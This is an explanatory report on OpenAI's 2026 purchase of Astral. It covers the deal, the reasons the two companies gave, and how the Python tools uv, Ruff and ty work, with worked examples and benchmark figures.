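# OpenAI's acquisition of Astral, maker of the Python tools uv, Ruff and ty

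## Astral, Codex and the terms of the deal

Astral makes tools for programmers who use Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. Charlie Marsh, a programmer in New York, founded the company in 2022. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 19 March 2026 that it was buying Astral and that Astral's staff would join the group that builds Codex, OpenAI's AI system for writing and maintaining software. Neither side disclosed the price. Astral has been a team inside OpenAI since about the start of May 2026.

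Astral's three main tools, uv, Ruff and ty, had several million users by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026). Astral publishes their code under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone copy, change and redistribute it. OpenAI and its competitors could therefore already use the tools for free when OpenAI bought the company.

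### What the three tools do

Suppose someone keeps a month of rainfall readings in a text file and wants a chart of them. The whole project might be one short Python program:

```python
import os
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt


def average(readings: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)


rain = open("rain.txt").read().split()
plt.plot(rain)
plt.title( f"Average: {average(rain)} mm" )
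plt.savefig("rain.png")
```

The second line brings in Matplotlib, which draws charts. Matplotlib is a package, a published unit of reusable code. Most Python programmers download packages from a public index called PyPI. Matplotlib needs about ten other packages to work, so even this small program depends on a lot of other people's code.

A second project on the same computer may need an older version of Matplotlib. A virtual environment allows this by giving each project its own set of installed packages. If the owner sends the program to a colleague a year later, newer versions of the packages may behave differently. A lockfile records the exact version of every package the project uses, so the colleague can install the same ones.

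The program also has faults that software can find without running it. Its first line imports `os`, a part of Python that the program never uses, and a linter, which flags suspect code, would report that line. A formatter, which lays code out uniformly, would delete the harmless stray spaces inside the brackets after `plt.title`. The serious mistake is that `average` needs a list of numbers (`list[float]`), but the program passes it pieces of text because it never converts what it reads from the file. Adding them up would crash the program. A type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, would report the mistake before the program runs.

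uv installs the packages, creates the virtual environment, writes the lockfile and, if the computer lacks the right version of Python, downloads that too. Ruff is both the linter and the formatter. ty is the type checker.

### Coding agents and Codex

Early AI coding assistants suggested the rest of a line as the programmer typed it, whereas a coding agent takes on a whole task. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. If asked to mark the wettest day on the rainfall chart, an agent would read the program, add a few lines and run it. After getting the error message about text and numbers, it would fix the fault and run the program again. A language model makes the decisions, and the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the output.

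uv, Ruff and ty all run as typed commands, so an agent can use them much as a person does. Michael Kennedy, who hosts the podcast Talk Python, has standing instructions for his agents to run Ruff's formatter and linter whenever they finish a piece of work. He finds that this catches mistakes, such as an import of something that does not exist. He described the habit while interviewing Marsh for Talk Python's *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026), recorded on 2 June 2026, which is also the fullest account of the sale from anyone who took part in it.

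OpenAI's Codex of 2021 completed lines of code, while the current product of the same name carries out whole tasks in the background, either on the programmer's own machine or on OpenAI's servers. *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, explains this difference. In 2025 OpenAI released an open-source command-line version, and a month later a cloud version inside ChatGPT that could run several agents at once, as *Your Robot Dev Team* reported. On the day of the Astral announcement, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) said Codex could write software features, fix bugs and run tests.

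In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which applies the same agent techniques as Codex to tasks outside programming. Codex remained the company's "dedicated coding agent", as a host at OpenAI's online forum called it, and the two now share the ChatGPT desktop app. A month before the launch, Marsh told Kennedy that a very significant share of the people using the Codex app at OpenAI were not software engineers.

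### From side project to company

Ruff, a linter, came first. Marsh had left his job to start a company without knowing what it would do, and he told Kennedy that Ruff was a side project he was not really meant to spend time on. The idea came from his previous employer, where checking a large body of Python code had taken up far too much of his team's time. He suspected that such tools could run much faster if he wrote them in Rust, a language that produces quicker programs than Python. He released an early version of Ruff in August 2022.

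Casey Aylward, an investor at the venture capital firm Accel, had met Marsh earlier that year and then came across Ruff while looking through new Rust projects on GitHub. A linter did not look like a large business, but in *Astral*, a history that Accel published on the day of the OpenAI announcement, Aylward recalls being persuaded by a story about Ruff's users. Ruff finished so quickly that they thought it was broken, and they put errors into their code on purpose to see whether it would find them. Aylward and Marsh agreed to work together in November 2022.

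Astral launched publicly on 18 April 2023, announcing $4 million in seed funding from Accel and a group of smaller investors that included founders of other developer-tool companies. Three people worked there, including one who had written Maturin, which packages Rust code for use in Python, and another who had been a core contributor to Rome, a set of JavaScript tools. Ruff had passed a million downloads a month. In the launch post, Marsh said the tools would stay free and permissively licensed, and Astral would make money by selling services built on top of them.

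The formatter came next, as part of Ruff. Shortly afterwards, Accel led a second investment round, the Series A, and took a seat on the board. Astral then turned to installing packages, having until then made only tools that analysed code without running it. Marsh thought that a firm that wanted to be *the* Python tooling company had to make packaging feel different, while Aylward remembers the move as a big bet and says nobody could predict how it would be received. uv came out in February 2024 and soon became more important than Ruff. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (2026), calls it the most impactful of Astral's projects "by far".

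ty is the youngest of the three. Douglas Creager, an engineer who came from GitHub, wrote in *Starting at Astral* (2024) that he would be working on type checking as an addition to Ruff. It became a separate tool, and in June 2026 it had still not reached a stable release.

Andreessen Horowitz, another large venture capital firm, led a Series B round. Marsh thanked the lead investors by name in the post announcing the sale, but gave no sums or dates. Willison looked for earlier announcements of the Series A and Series B and could find none. The investors had backed a company that was meant to become a business in its own right, and in 2025 Marsh began to work seriously on bringing in revenue, starting with pyx, a paid package registry. The conversations with OpenAI came after that.

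### How the sale proceeded

The first document was a letter of intent, which Marsh signed at his niece's birthday party. Such a letter shows that both sides are serious and, as he explained to Kennedy, binds them in some respects without confirming the deal. He did not say when the party was. During the interview, he remarked that the entire company was probably "extremely distracted" for a while. Kennedy then brought up a graph of changes to uv's code and found a dip around 13 to 19 February 2026, and Marsh seemed to think the dates were about right. This is weak evidence that the busiest part of the negotiations came about a month before the announcement, but it does not date the letter.

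OpenAI and Astral announced a formal agreement on 19 March 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that closing, when ownership would change hands, depended on "customary closing conditions", including regulatory approval, but did not name the regulator. The two companies would remain separate and independent until then. The Astral team would join Codex only after closing, and OpenAI's promise to support the open-source tools was also a plan for after closing. Astral therefore remained independent and still owned uv, Ruff and ty through the rest of March and April.

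Astral's team joined OpenAI around the start of May. Marsh said on 2 June that he and his colleagues had joined "about a month ago". He was speaking from memory and had just misdated the March announcement to April, but he was describing his first weeks in a new job, so he is unlikely to have been far off. Because the team was to move only after the sale closed, it must have closed by then, roughly six weeks after the announcement.

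Neither company appears to have published the exact closing date. A 19 June notice from Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm that acted for Astral, refers to the acquisition in the past tense but doesn't say when it closed. In late October 2026, the top of Astral's home page, *High-performance Python tooling*, still said "Astral to join OpenAI as part of the Codex team", which had been out of date for almost six months. Marsh, formerly Astral's chief executive, now leads the Astral team within the Codex group.

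### What remains undisclosed

The day after the announcement, Swagath (2026) reported in *OpenAI to expand Codex with Astral acquisition amid AI rivalry* that neither company had disclosed the financial terms. The price is still unknown, as is the form of payment, which could have been cash, OpenAI shares or a mixture. Willison guessed that Astral's investors would exchange their holdings for a stake in OpenAI.

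The guess is reasonable because OpenAI had used shares for an acquisition before. In December 2025 it agreed to pay in stock for Neptune, a Polish maker of tools for tracking the training of AI models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) also cited a report that the price was below $400 million. Even less is known about the terms of the Astral deal, and the Neptune purchase does not show how OpenAI paid for Astral.

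Retention terms are also missing. Buyers of small technology companies often make part of the payment depend on key employees staying for a set time, and such terms would help show how much OpenAI was paying for the people and how much for the software. Marsh told Kennedy that there was a lot he could not say about the process, but that he had wanted a good outcome for employees with families to support. Gunderson Dettmer lists executive compensation specialists among the lawyers who worked on the sale, but such lawyers work on many acquisitions, so their involvement is little evidence of what Astral's staff agreed to.

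OpenAI is unlikely to disclose the price soon because it is still a private company. A public company has to publish accounts, and a large enough purchase would show up in them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but by September it had ruled out going public that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed, so even a public prospectus might not separately list the price of a company as small as Astral.

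Without a price or terms, OpenAI's reasons for wanting Astral have to be inferred from what the two companies have said, what the software does, whether experiments show that tools of this kind help coding agents, and what OpenAI has since built into Codex. Market figures and the conduct of rival firms help show how the purchase affects competition between AI coding tools. For Python's users, the useful evidence is download counts, the record of releases and changes since May 2026, and what happened to other open-source projects when a company bought them or their users set up an independent copy.

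## Why the two companies say they did it

OpenAI and Astral each published an announcement on 19 March 2026, and Marsh talked about his company in several interviews that year. Everyone involved had an interest in how the deal looked. OpenAI was promoting Codex, Marsh was reassuring his users, and by the time he explained the reasons in detail, in June, he worked for OpenAI. These statements are good evidence of what the companies promised and of facts the speakers knew first-hand, such as how Astral divided its staff. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a company can publish respectable reasons and leave out the decisive one. The fullest account of OpenAI's reasons also comes from the seller, Marsh.

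### The announcements of 19 March

OpenAI wrote mostly about Codex, its coding agent. Codex had over 2 million weekly users, three times as many as at the start of the year, and usage had grown fivefold. OpenAI wanted it to take part in "the entire development workflow", which meant planning changes, modifying code, running tools, verifying results and maintaining software over time. The company wrote that Astral's tools "sit directly in that workflow".

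On a project like the rainfall chart, ty could verify that `average` receives numbers, and uv could update Matplotlib and record the new version in the lockfile, but none of the three tools helps an agent plan a change. OpenAI wrote about gaining Astral's "engineering expertise" as well as its tooling, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, talked about bringing in the team's "expertise and ecosystem".

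In his post for Astral, Marsh based his case on the company's original purpose of making programming more productive. He put open source "at the heart" of Astral's story and repeated a line from 2023 that making Python programmers even 1% more productive would have compounding benefits. He argued that AI was changing how people build software, so working at the frontier of AI was the most useful thing Astral could do, and he called Codex "that frontier".

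A few weeks earlier, Marsh had been relying on a competitor's coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. *More productive but a lot less fun* (McKinney, 2026) summarises a podcast interview in which he described running four Claude Code sessions side by side. The episode came out on 24 February and was co-hosted by Wes McKinney, a veteran Python programmer. In the transcript from the podcast's producer (Posit, 2026), Marsh names Claude Code and Codex together as tools that had changed how Astral worked. He may have changed his mind by March, since coding agents were improving quickly, but his praise for Codex is poor evidence that he had compared the two and found Codex better.

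The announcements probably differ in emphasis because they were written for different readers. OpenAI was addressing people who choose between coding agents, and Marsh was addressing people who had to decide whether to keep using uv. Both companies described the same plan and used the phrase "work more seamlessly with Codex". They had evidently coordinated their announcements, so neither independently confirms the other.

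### What they promised

The undertakings about the tools were short, and their exact wording matters:

- OpenAI: "after closing OpenAI plans to support Astral's open source products"
- OpenAI, further down: "we'll continue to support these open source projects"
- OpenAI, on Codex: "over time, we'll explore deeper integrations"
- Marsh, for Astral: "OpenAI will continue supporting our open source tools after the deal closes"
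- Marsh, on his team: "We'll keep building in the open, alongside our community"

"Plans to support" describes an intention, which OpenAI could change without breaking its word. "We'll continue to support" and Marsh's version are both firmer, but Marsh was speaking for a company he did not run. Neither company defined "support", which could mean a full team adding new features or one engineer fixing security holes. They also did not say how many people would work on the tools, or for how long.

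The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Astral* reported that OpenAI "will keep the tools open source", but OpenAI had not promised that much, and neither company mentioned the licences. OpenAI did make such a promise in November 2026, when it agreed to buy Pierre, a maker of code-browsing tools. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reported that Pierre's open-source projects "will remain open-source" and that OpenAI will keep contributing to them.

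Neither company mentioned a foundation, a non-profit body that could own the projects and look after them if OpenAI lost interest. OpenAI knew of the option. It had recently hired the creator of OpenClaw, another open-source project, which Willison noted was moving to a foundation. The companies also announced no change in who would make decisions about Astral's tools and no period of guaranteed funding.

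They also left out pyx, Astral's paid package registry, although about a quarter of the team, including Marsh, had been working on the commercial side of the business. Willison noticed the omission the same day and doubted that such a registry made sense inside OpenAI. In June, Marsh said the team would wind down the hosted service.

Douglas Creager, the Astral engineer, said the team was committed "right now" to maintaining the tools with the same care as before, in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News that Willison quoted. He acknowledged that "no one can guarantee" what would happen years later, and said this was why Astral had chosen licences that let other people take the code and continue developing it.

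Marsh similarly said on Talk Python that words would not convince everybody and that people should judge the team by its actions. Soon after joining OpenAI, he and his colleagues had written down what they wanted to be able to say about the tools a year later, in about May 2027. The first item was that the tools were still open source.

### The reasons Marsh gave in June

Kennedy asked Marsh whether OpenAI had mainly wanted uv or Ruff. He could imagine a use for either. Agents often navigate a codebase by searching for text, and Kennedy wondered whether a tool like Ruff, which parses a program's structure, could help Codex understand the code more deeply.

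Marsh said, without picking a particular tool, that OpenAI had a lot of Python and Rust, that Astral worked where the two meet, and that OpenAI already used Astral's software heavily. Part of the purpose was therefore to speed up OpenAI's own programmers. In another interview, The Peterman Pod's *OpenAI Eng & Dev Tools Founder*, he said that OpenAI was "betting heavily on Rust".

He also said that many of Astral's users had begun to build software with agents, and that he wanted tools that worked well for both agents and people. He believed, and thought OpenAI did too, that this would be easier if one company designed the model, the harness and the tools together.

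Marsh gave no example, but type errors would make a good one. ty currently reports each mistake in a human-readable message. A company in charge of all three parts could have the harness run ty after every edit, reword the messages until the model fixed more mistakes on the first attempt, and train the next model on the successful repairs. Because ty's code is open, an outside company could do some of this too, but it would have to maintain its own version of ty or persuade Astral to accept its changes.

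Marsh was already thinking about agents before the announcement. In the February interview, McKinney suggested that Python might lose ground to languages such as Go and Rust, because agents work faster in a language with quick tests and programs that are easy to distribute. Marsh did not dismiss the idea, and said Astral wanted to make Python a great choice for agents, perhaps through faster testing or by turning Python programs into standalone files. McKinney also feared that people would stop adopting new tools because their language models could not use them. A small toolmaker can do little about that, which gave Astral some reason to work with a company that trains models. Talks with OpenAI were probably under way by then, but Astral would have faced these problems even without a sale.

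The last reason he gave for OpenAI's interest was that it respected what a small team had achieved. OpenAI thought the same people could have a larger effect on a bigger platform.

Marsh had his own reasons to sell. As an independent company, Astral had to concentrate on Python and choose projects that fitted a realistic plan for making money. At OpenAI, the team no longer needs a paid product. Marsh told Kennedy that the team might release more open-source software than it would have alone, and that it was considering experiments with tools for Rust. He admitted that this was easy to say and hard to prove.

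It is less clear how badly Astral needed a buyer. A commenter in ibraheemdev's Hacker News thread *Astral to Join OpenAI* claimed that the company had spent its investors' money and needed an exit. Marsh described a healthier business on The Peterman Pod, saying that investors had initiated all three of his funding rounds, that their only consistent criticism was that he could have been more aggressive, and that revenue from pyx "grew pretty well". But he gave no figures, and a founder has little reason to disclose a shortage of cash. He did tell Kennedy that he now felt less "existential stress" about keeping the company from failing.

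He also said that starting Astral had not felt especially stressful because he had little to lose, but that he later had a team of 20 people depending on him. His wish for a good outcome for them helps explain why he sold, though another buyer could have provided that too.

### Product, engineers or OpenAI's own work

OpenAI may have bought Astral to get the tools for Codex, to hire the engineers who wrote them, or to speed up programming within OpenAI itself. These purposes are compatible, and Marsh called his explanation "a mix of things", but each would lead OpenAI to treat the tools differently after the sale.

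The explanation that OpenAI bought Astral for its tools fits the March announcement best. OpenAI wrote about "integrating these systems with Codex", and Aylward, the Accel investor, expected AI to write more and more code that somebody would have to analyse and validate. Bloomberg Law also described the tools as a way to broaden what Codex offers developers.

OpenAI did not need to buy Astral to build the tools into Codex, because their licences already allowed it. But the licences did not give OpenAI the authority to decide which features came next, or a direct relationship with the programmers who already relied on the tools. If OpenAI mainly wanted the product, Codex should eventually include the tools or run them without being told to, and the tools should gain features designed for agents. OpenAI would also have a strong reason to keep paying to maintain the tools.

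Willison was not convinced that building the tools into an agent would work much better than telling the agent when to run them, though he said he might not be imaginative enough. If he is right, integration alone was a weak reason to buy Astral.

**Buying the engineers.** Willison found OpenAI's message "slightly confusing" because Codex's command-line program is written in Rust and Astral had some of the best Rust engineers in the industry. They could work directly on Codex, whatever happened to uv. He suggested that one engineer alone, known as BurntSushi, who wrote the search tool ripgrep, might be worth the purchase price. Astral had about 23 people in February. Marsh told Posit that he had deliberately hired from outside the Python world, including several people best known for their work in Rust.

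OpenAI's references to expertise and Marsh's remark about OpenAI's respect for the team fit this explanation. The Hacker News commenter who thought Astral was short of money also called the deal an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to hire the staff.

Willison thought OpenAI wanted both Astral's products and its engineers, but he warned from experience that such an acquisition can later become one for talent only. This can happen without an announcement, as managers move engineers one by one to more urgent projects until the original software gets fewer releases and its users wait longer for answers. If OpenAI mainly wanted the engineers, uv, Ruff and ty would probably decline in this way while Astral's staff took on more of the work on Codex.

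Steady releases would not rule it out, however. Marsh told Posit that Astral could attract such good people partly because it offered them open-source work on programming tools in Rust. OpenAI may have to let them continue that work to keep them. In June, Marsh said that roughly as many people as before were working on the open-source tools, while some of the team were starting experimental projects. He had been at OpenAI for only a month, which was too short to show whether that balance would last.

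When Kennedy asked Marsh in June, the first reason he gave was speeding up OpenAI's own work. Neither company had mentioned OpenAI's internal use of the tools in March. His best example was ty, which Astral had tested mainly on the code for pyx, an only moderately large codebase. OpenAI has many more kinds of code, partly because its researchers and product engineers work differently. The team wanted ty to be ready as OpenAI's default type checker before ty's stable release, and was using the problems it found there to decide what to fix first. Marsh intended to pass the improvements on to everyone.

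If this were the main purpose, the team would probably put OpenAI's needs first more and more, and leave problems that affect only other users for later. Marsh told Talk Python that internal needs were already shaping the plans for ty "a little bit", but that the team was still fixing things that probably mattered little to OpenAI.

This looks like a weak main reason for buying a whole company. OpenAI was already using the tools, could write its own improvements to them, and could have paid Astral for help. Saving every programmer a little time can still be worth a lot of money at a large company, but Marsh did not say how much time OpenAI expected to save.

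## How uv, Ruff and ty work

uv does more than Ruff or ty. When someone adds Matplotlib to the rainfall project, uv works out which other packages Matplotlib needs, chooses a version of each, records the versions in a lockfile and installs the packages in the project's virtual environment.

### Reading what a package needs

For years, an installer had to run part of a Python package to find out what else the package needed. The requirements were in a script called `setup.py`, and the script sometimes needed other packages before it would run. In *How uv got so fast* (2025), Andrew Nesbitt, a software developer who writes about package managers, says that Python's standard installer, pip, had to download a package, run its code, fail, install whatever was missing and try again. This was also a security risk, because pip was running a stranger's code just to read the package's requirements.

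Between 2016 and 2022, Python's developers agreed on a series of standards that replaced the script with a plain list. The last of them lets a package index offer each package's metadata, which describes the package and its requirements, as a small separate file. PyPI adopted it in May 2023, nine months before Astral released uv. Nesbitt argues that nobody could have shipped a tool like uv in 2020.

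uv first asks the index for that small file. PyPI provides it, but many commercial indexes do not, according to Marsh, in *uv*, a talk he gave at the trading firm Jane Street. uv then makes use of the format in which packages arrive. A ready-to-install package, known as a wheel, is an ordinary zip archive with a table of contents at the end. uv requests only the last part of the archive, finds the position of the metadata in the table and requests those bytes alone. For PyTorch, a machine-learning package whose wheels run to hundreds of megabytes, two small requests replace a very large download.

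If that fails too, uv downloads the whole wheel. It builds the package from source code only when there is no wheel, which can still require running `setup.py`. Nesbitt says the fast methods cover 99% of cases but doesn't explain how he got that number.

uv saves further requests by making an assumption. NumPy 2.3.2, a package for numerical work, has 73 wheels for different computers and versions of Python. uv reads the metadata once and assumes that all 73 wheels have the same requirements. Python's standards do not guarantee this, as Astral's *Resolver internals* acknowledges, but Astral knew of no major package that still broke the rule. A package that did break it could leave a project with a lockfile that fails on some computers.

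### Finding versions that fit together

A Python program can load only one version of a package, because Python keeps track of loaded packages by name. Rust and Node, which runs JavaScript, allow two versions in the same program, so their installers can resolve a conflict by adding a second copy. uv has to find one version of each package that is compatible with all the others. No known method is fast for every set of requirements, and in the worst case uv has to try every combination of versions.

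uv uses a method called PubGrub, which came from the package manager for the Dart language. Suppose a project asks for packages A and B, and both need a third package, C. A 2.0 needs a C below version 2, while the older A 1.0 accepts any C. B has only one version, 1.0, which needs C 2.0 or later. C is available as 1.0 and 2.0.

| Step | What uv does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks A 2.0, the newest A | C must be below 2 |
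| 2 | Picks B 1.0, the only B | C must also be 2 or later, which is impossible |
| 3 | Records that A 2.0 and B 1.0 cannot go together, and looks for another B | There is no other B, so uv rejects A 2.0 |
| 4 | Picks A 1.0 | Any C will do |
| 5 | Picks B 1.0 again | C must be 2 or later |
| 6 | Picks C 2.0 | Every requirement is met |

uv therefore installs A 1.0, B 1.0 and C 2.0. The project gets an old version of A because B leaves no alternative. If the owner had insisted on A 2.0, there would be no solution, and uv would use the conflicts it had recorded to write an error message along these lines:

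```text
Because A==2.0 depends on C<2 and B==1.0 depends on C>=2,
A==2.0 and B==1.0 are incompatible.
And because your project depends on A==2.0 and B==1.0,
your project's requirements are unsatisfiable.
```

The record made in step 3 matters more in a large project. If uv chose versions of 30 unrelated packages after choosing A and before choosing B, a simpler solver could try many combinations of those 30 and hit the same conflict between A and B each time, while PubGrub rules out the pair once. Most projects need little of this, because the newest versions usually work together. Astral says loading metadata, even from the cache, takes longer than any other part of the process.

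The order in which uv chooses packages also affects the result. uv starts with packages that the project requires at an exact version, then takes the rest roughly in the order it encounters them. If A came first and conflicted with B, an early version of uv kept the newest A and tried older and older versions of B, even when a slightly older A would have solved the problem. Astral found that this was slow for Sentry, an error-tracking service with a large Python codebase, and that in other projects it could result in a very old B. uv now chooses B first after five such conflicts.

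### One lockfile for several platforms

Some packages need other packages only on certain operating systems. Click, which helps programs read typed commands, needs a package called Colorama on Windows but not on a Mac. If a Mac user recorded only the packages on their own machine, a colleague on Windows would be missing Colorama. uv avoids this by writing a lockfile that covers every operating system and Python version the project supports.

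uv first assumes that all the conditions are true, then notes which packages apply where. This doesn't work if the conditions contradict each other. In Marsh's example, a project needs version 2 of Pydantic, a package for checking data, on Windows and an older version everywhere else. uv splits the problem in two, solves each half and merges the answers. The lockfile then has two entries for Pydantic, one for Windows and one for everything else.

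Merging the two halves was difficult. A package that both halves need gets the condition "on Windows or not on Windows", which uv has to simplify to "always". In one of Astral's hardest tests, the conditions on each package came to tens of kilobytes of text. One of Marsh's colleagues wrote a second solver just to simplify them.

uv can also choose different versions for different releases of Python. Astral's *Resolution* gives the example of a project that needs NumPy and supports Python 3.8 and later. uv would choose NumPy 1.24.4 for people on Python 3.8, 2.0.2 for those on 3.9 and 2.2.0 for everyone on a newer Python. A team that would rather have everyone on the same version can change a setting, and uv will pick 1.24.4 for all of them. Whichever it picks, uv keeps the versions in an existing lockfile until someone asks for an upgrade or a requirement changes.

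All this makes the lockfile slower to write. CodSpeed, a service that tracks software speed, timed uv on the requirements of Jupyter, a tool for interactive programming, with the metadata already cached. In CodSpeed's *Attempt to use reflink on Windows*, choosing versions for one platform took about 45 milliseconds and choosing them for all platforms took about 150. Some other tools have to run a solver again when installing from a finished lockfile, but uv only reads the entries that apply to the computer.

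A universal lockfile does not guarantee that every package can be installed on every computer. PyTorch, for example, publishes prebuilt wheels but no source package, so uv cannot install it on a computer for which there is no wheel. Astral says unsupported computers are among the most common problems for uv's users.

### The shared cache

Suppose ten projects on one computer all need the same version of a 500 MB package. pip copies the package into each project's virtual environment, so the ten copies take up 5 GB. uv unpacks the package once, in a shared cache, and links its files into each environment, so the total stays close to 500 MB.

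The saving is lost if the cache and the environments are on different file systems, such as two separate disks. Astral's *Caching* warns that uv cannot then link the files and has to copy them, which is slower. The computer would hold ten copies and the cached original, 5.5 GB in all.

uv uses two kinds of link. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so a programmer who edits an installed package while hunting for a bug changes it in every environment that shares it. A copy-on-write clone shares storage with the original only until someone changes one of them, which avoids the problem. According to Astral, clones are the default on macOS and Linux, and hard links on Windows. Linux got clones only in February 2026, when uv began to try them first, then hard links and finally ordinary copies, as the release notes in *pypi uv 0.10.5* (2026) record.

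Marsh thinks the cache is probably the biggest reason uv is fast and feels fast. Most people who install a package have installed it before on the same machine, so uv usually has nothing to download or unpack. He wants people to treat virtual environments as disposable. With slower tools, programmers tend to protect a working environment because rebuilding it takes so long.

The cache helps much less on machines that start out empty, as they do in many automated testing services. Astral recommends deleting the downloaded wheels at the end of each test run, because downloading them again is often faster than saving and restoring them. A coding agent on a new cloud machine would also start with an empty cache unless its operator had filled it beforehand.

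### Prebuilt copies of Python

uv uses a suitable Python that is already on the computer if it finds one, and otherwise downloads one. Astral's *Python versions* explains that the downloads come from a separate Astral project, python-build-standalone, because the Python project does not publish builds that uv could distribute.

An ordinary build of Python is hard to move on Linux or macOS because it contains the paths of folders on the machine where it was built and relies on libraries from that machine. On Linux, many people therefore compile Python from source, which is slow and fails if something it needs is missing. python-build-standalone puts the libraries inside the Python program and makes Python look for its files relative to its own location, so a user can unpack the download in any folder and run it.

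These copies may also run faster than ones users compile themselves. python-build-standalone's *Python Standalone Builds* lists several optimisations, including one that compiles Python based on how it behaves in use. Pyenv, a popular tool that compiles Python on the user's machine, omits such optimisations by default, according to Astral (2024). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install Python with uv* shows uv installing Python 3.13.13 in 628 milliseconds on a Mac with an Apple processor. This single example includes no comparison, but compiling an optimised Python takes far longer.

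As a side effect of portability, special keys such as backspace may not work properly at Python's interactive prompt, because the bundled library that handles them may look for the terminal's settings in the wrong place. The python-build-standalone documentation (2025) treats this as a known quirk.

Gregory Szorc started the project, and Astral took it over on 17 December 2024 after maintaining it for most of that year. By then people had downloaded its builds more than 70 million times, and other tools relied on them, including Hatch, which competes with uv. When OpenAI bought Astral, it also took charge of a component that some of uv's competitors need.

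### How Ruff checks and repairs code

Ruff and ty look for faults in the code itself. A shortened version of the rainfall program still has the unused import for Ruff to find and the wrong type for ty:

```python
import os

def average(readings: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)

rain = open("rain.txt").read().split()
print(average(rain))
```

Ruff reports the first line:

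```text
F401 `os` imported but unused
```

Before Ruff, many projects ran several checkers in turn, perhaps one for unused imports, another for import order and a third for outdated expressions. Each checker had to read and parse every file. Parsing turns a program's text into a tree that shows its structure, such as which names belong to which function. Ruff parses each file once and runs all its rules on the result, so an extra rule adds little work. It also checks several files at the same time and skips those that have not changed since the last run.

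In CodSpeed's tests, reported in *Add fix safety section to docs*, Ruff checked one small file from NumPy with its default rules in about 0.2 milliseconds of simulated processor time. At that rate, a single processor core could check about 5,000 such files per second, though real projects also contain much larger files. Astral's home page quotes Nick Schrock, the founder of a data software company, as saying that Ruff is "nearly 1000x faster", but the quotation doesn't include what he compared it with or which code he used.

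Ruff can also fix many of the problems it finds. Here it would delete `import os` without changing how the program behaves. Astral labels a fix as safe if it preserves the meaning of the code and unsafe if it might not. Ruff applies only safe fixes unless the user asks for the others. Astral's *Ruff v0.1.0* explains that Python is so flexible that a tool cannot always tell whether a change is safe.

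One of Ruff's unsafe fixes applies to code that goes through a list in neighbouring pairs. Programmers often write this as `zip(letters, letters[1:])`, where `letters[1:]` is a copy of the list without its first item. Ruff can replace it with the neater `pairwise(letters)`. The result is the same for an ordinary list, but a programmer can define a new kind of list on which `[1:]` does something else, and the fix would then change what the program does. The fix can also delete comments, as Astral notes in the rule's documentation. Limiting automatic repairs to safe fixes reduces these risks, whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but leaves some problems unrepaired.

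### How ty finds wrong types

The program's other fault is invisible to Ruff, because each line is fine by itself. ty finds it by working out what kind of data each name refers to. Reading a file gives text, and `split` cuts text into a list of smaller pieces of text, so `rain` must be a list of text even though the program never says so. ty compares this with the type that `average` declares and reports the mismatch:

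```text
error[invalid-argument-type]: Argument to function `average` is incorrect
Expected `list[float]`, found `list[str]`
```

`str` is Python's name for text.

ty could not have found the mistake if the author had written `def average(readings):` without declaring a type. It treats an undeclared input as unknown and lets the program do anything with it, so it would report nothing and the program would still crash. Astral made this choice so that people can add types to old code bit by bit. Removing a declaration from working code should not produce new errors. The price is that ty misses real mistakes in code whose authors declared few types, and a lot of older Python is like that.

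ty does some checking even in functions that don't declare their types. For example, it would report an error if such a function added the number 5 to the text `"mm"`. mypy, the oldest of the widely used Python type checkers, skips the bodies of these functions by default.

Astral announced ty in December 2025 as a type checker and a language server, a program that runs behind a code editor and reports mistakes as the programmer types. A language server has to recheck the code after every edit. To avoid starting from scratch each time, ty breaks the work into small questions, such as what type a function named `average` returns, and stores each answer along with the other answers it depends on. After an edit, it recalculates only what the change could affect. Suppose 40 other files use `average`. If someone rewrites its calculation but leaves the declared types alone, ty has to check the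 new calculation, but the answers for the other 40 files still hold. If the function starts returning text, ty has to recheck every place that uses the result.

An early test of ty, which Astral then called Red Knot, gives a rough measure of the benefit. In CodSpeed's *Document comment policy around fix safety*, a first check took 66.8 milliseconds and a recheck after a change took 4.2, about one sixteenth of the time. ty was far from finished then, and the test did not include any other type checker.

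### What lies behind "10 to 100 times faster"

uv is typically 10 to 100 times faster than pip, according to Vervloesem (2026), in *Presto Python*, an article for Linux Magazine that credits Rust and clever caching. The range is wide because two very different situations fall within it. With a cold cache, uv has never seen the packages before and has to fetch everything. With a warm cache, the files and metadata are already on the computer.

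Before uv's release, Astral timed how long uv took to choose package versions and compared it with pip-tools, an add-on for pip that works out exact versions, and Poetry, a rival project manager. The times don't include installing the packages.

| Test | Cache | uv | Other tool | uv faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cold | 214 ms | pip-tools, 758 ms | 3.6 times |
| First | Warm | 8 ms | pip-tools, 384 ms | 48 times |
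| Second | Cold | 193 ms | pip-tools, 963 ms | 5 times |
| Second | Cold | 193 ms | Poetry, 901 ms | 4.7 times |

Astral ran the first test and added Poetry in the second. The machine is not named in either set of results. The cold-cache times also vary quite a bit, with pip-tools taking from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds in the second test. Even so, a warm cache makes a large difference. The 48-fold lead with a warm cache is well within the advertised range, while every cold-cache lead is less than tenfold.

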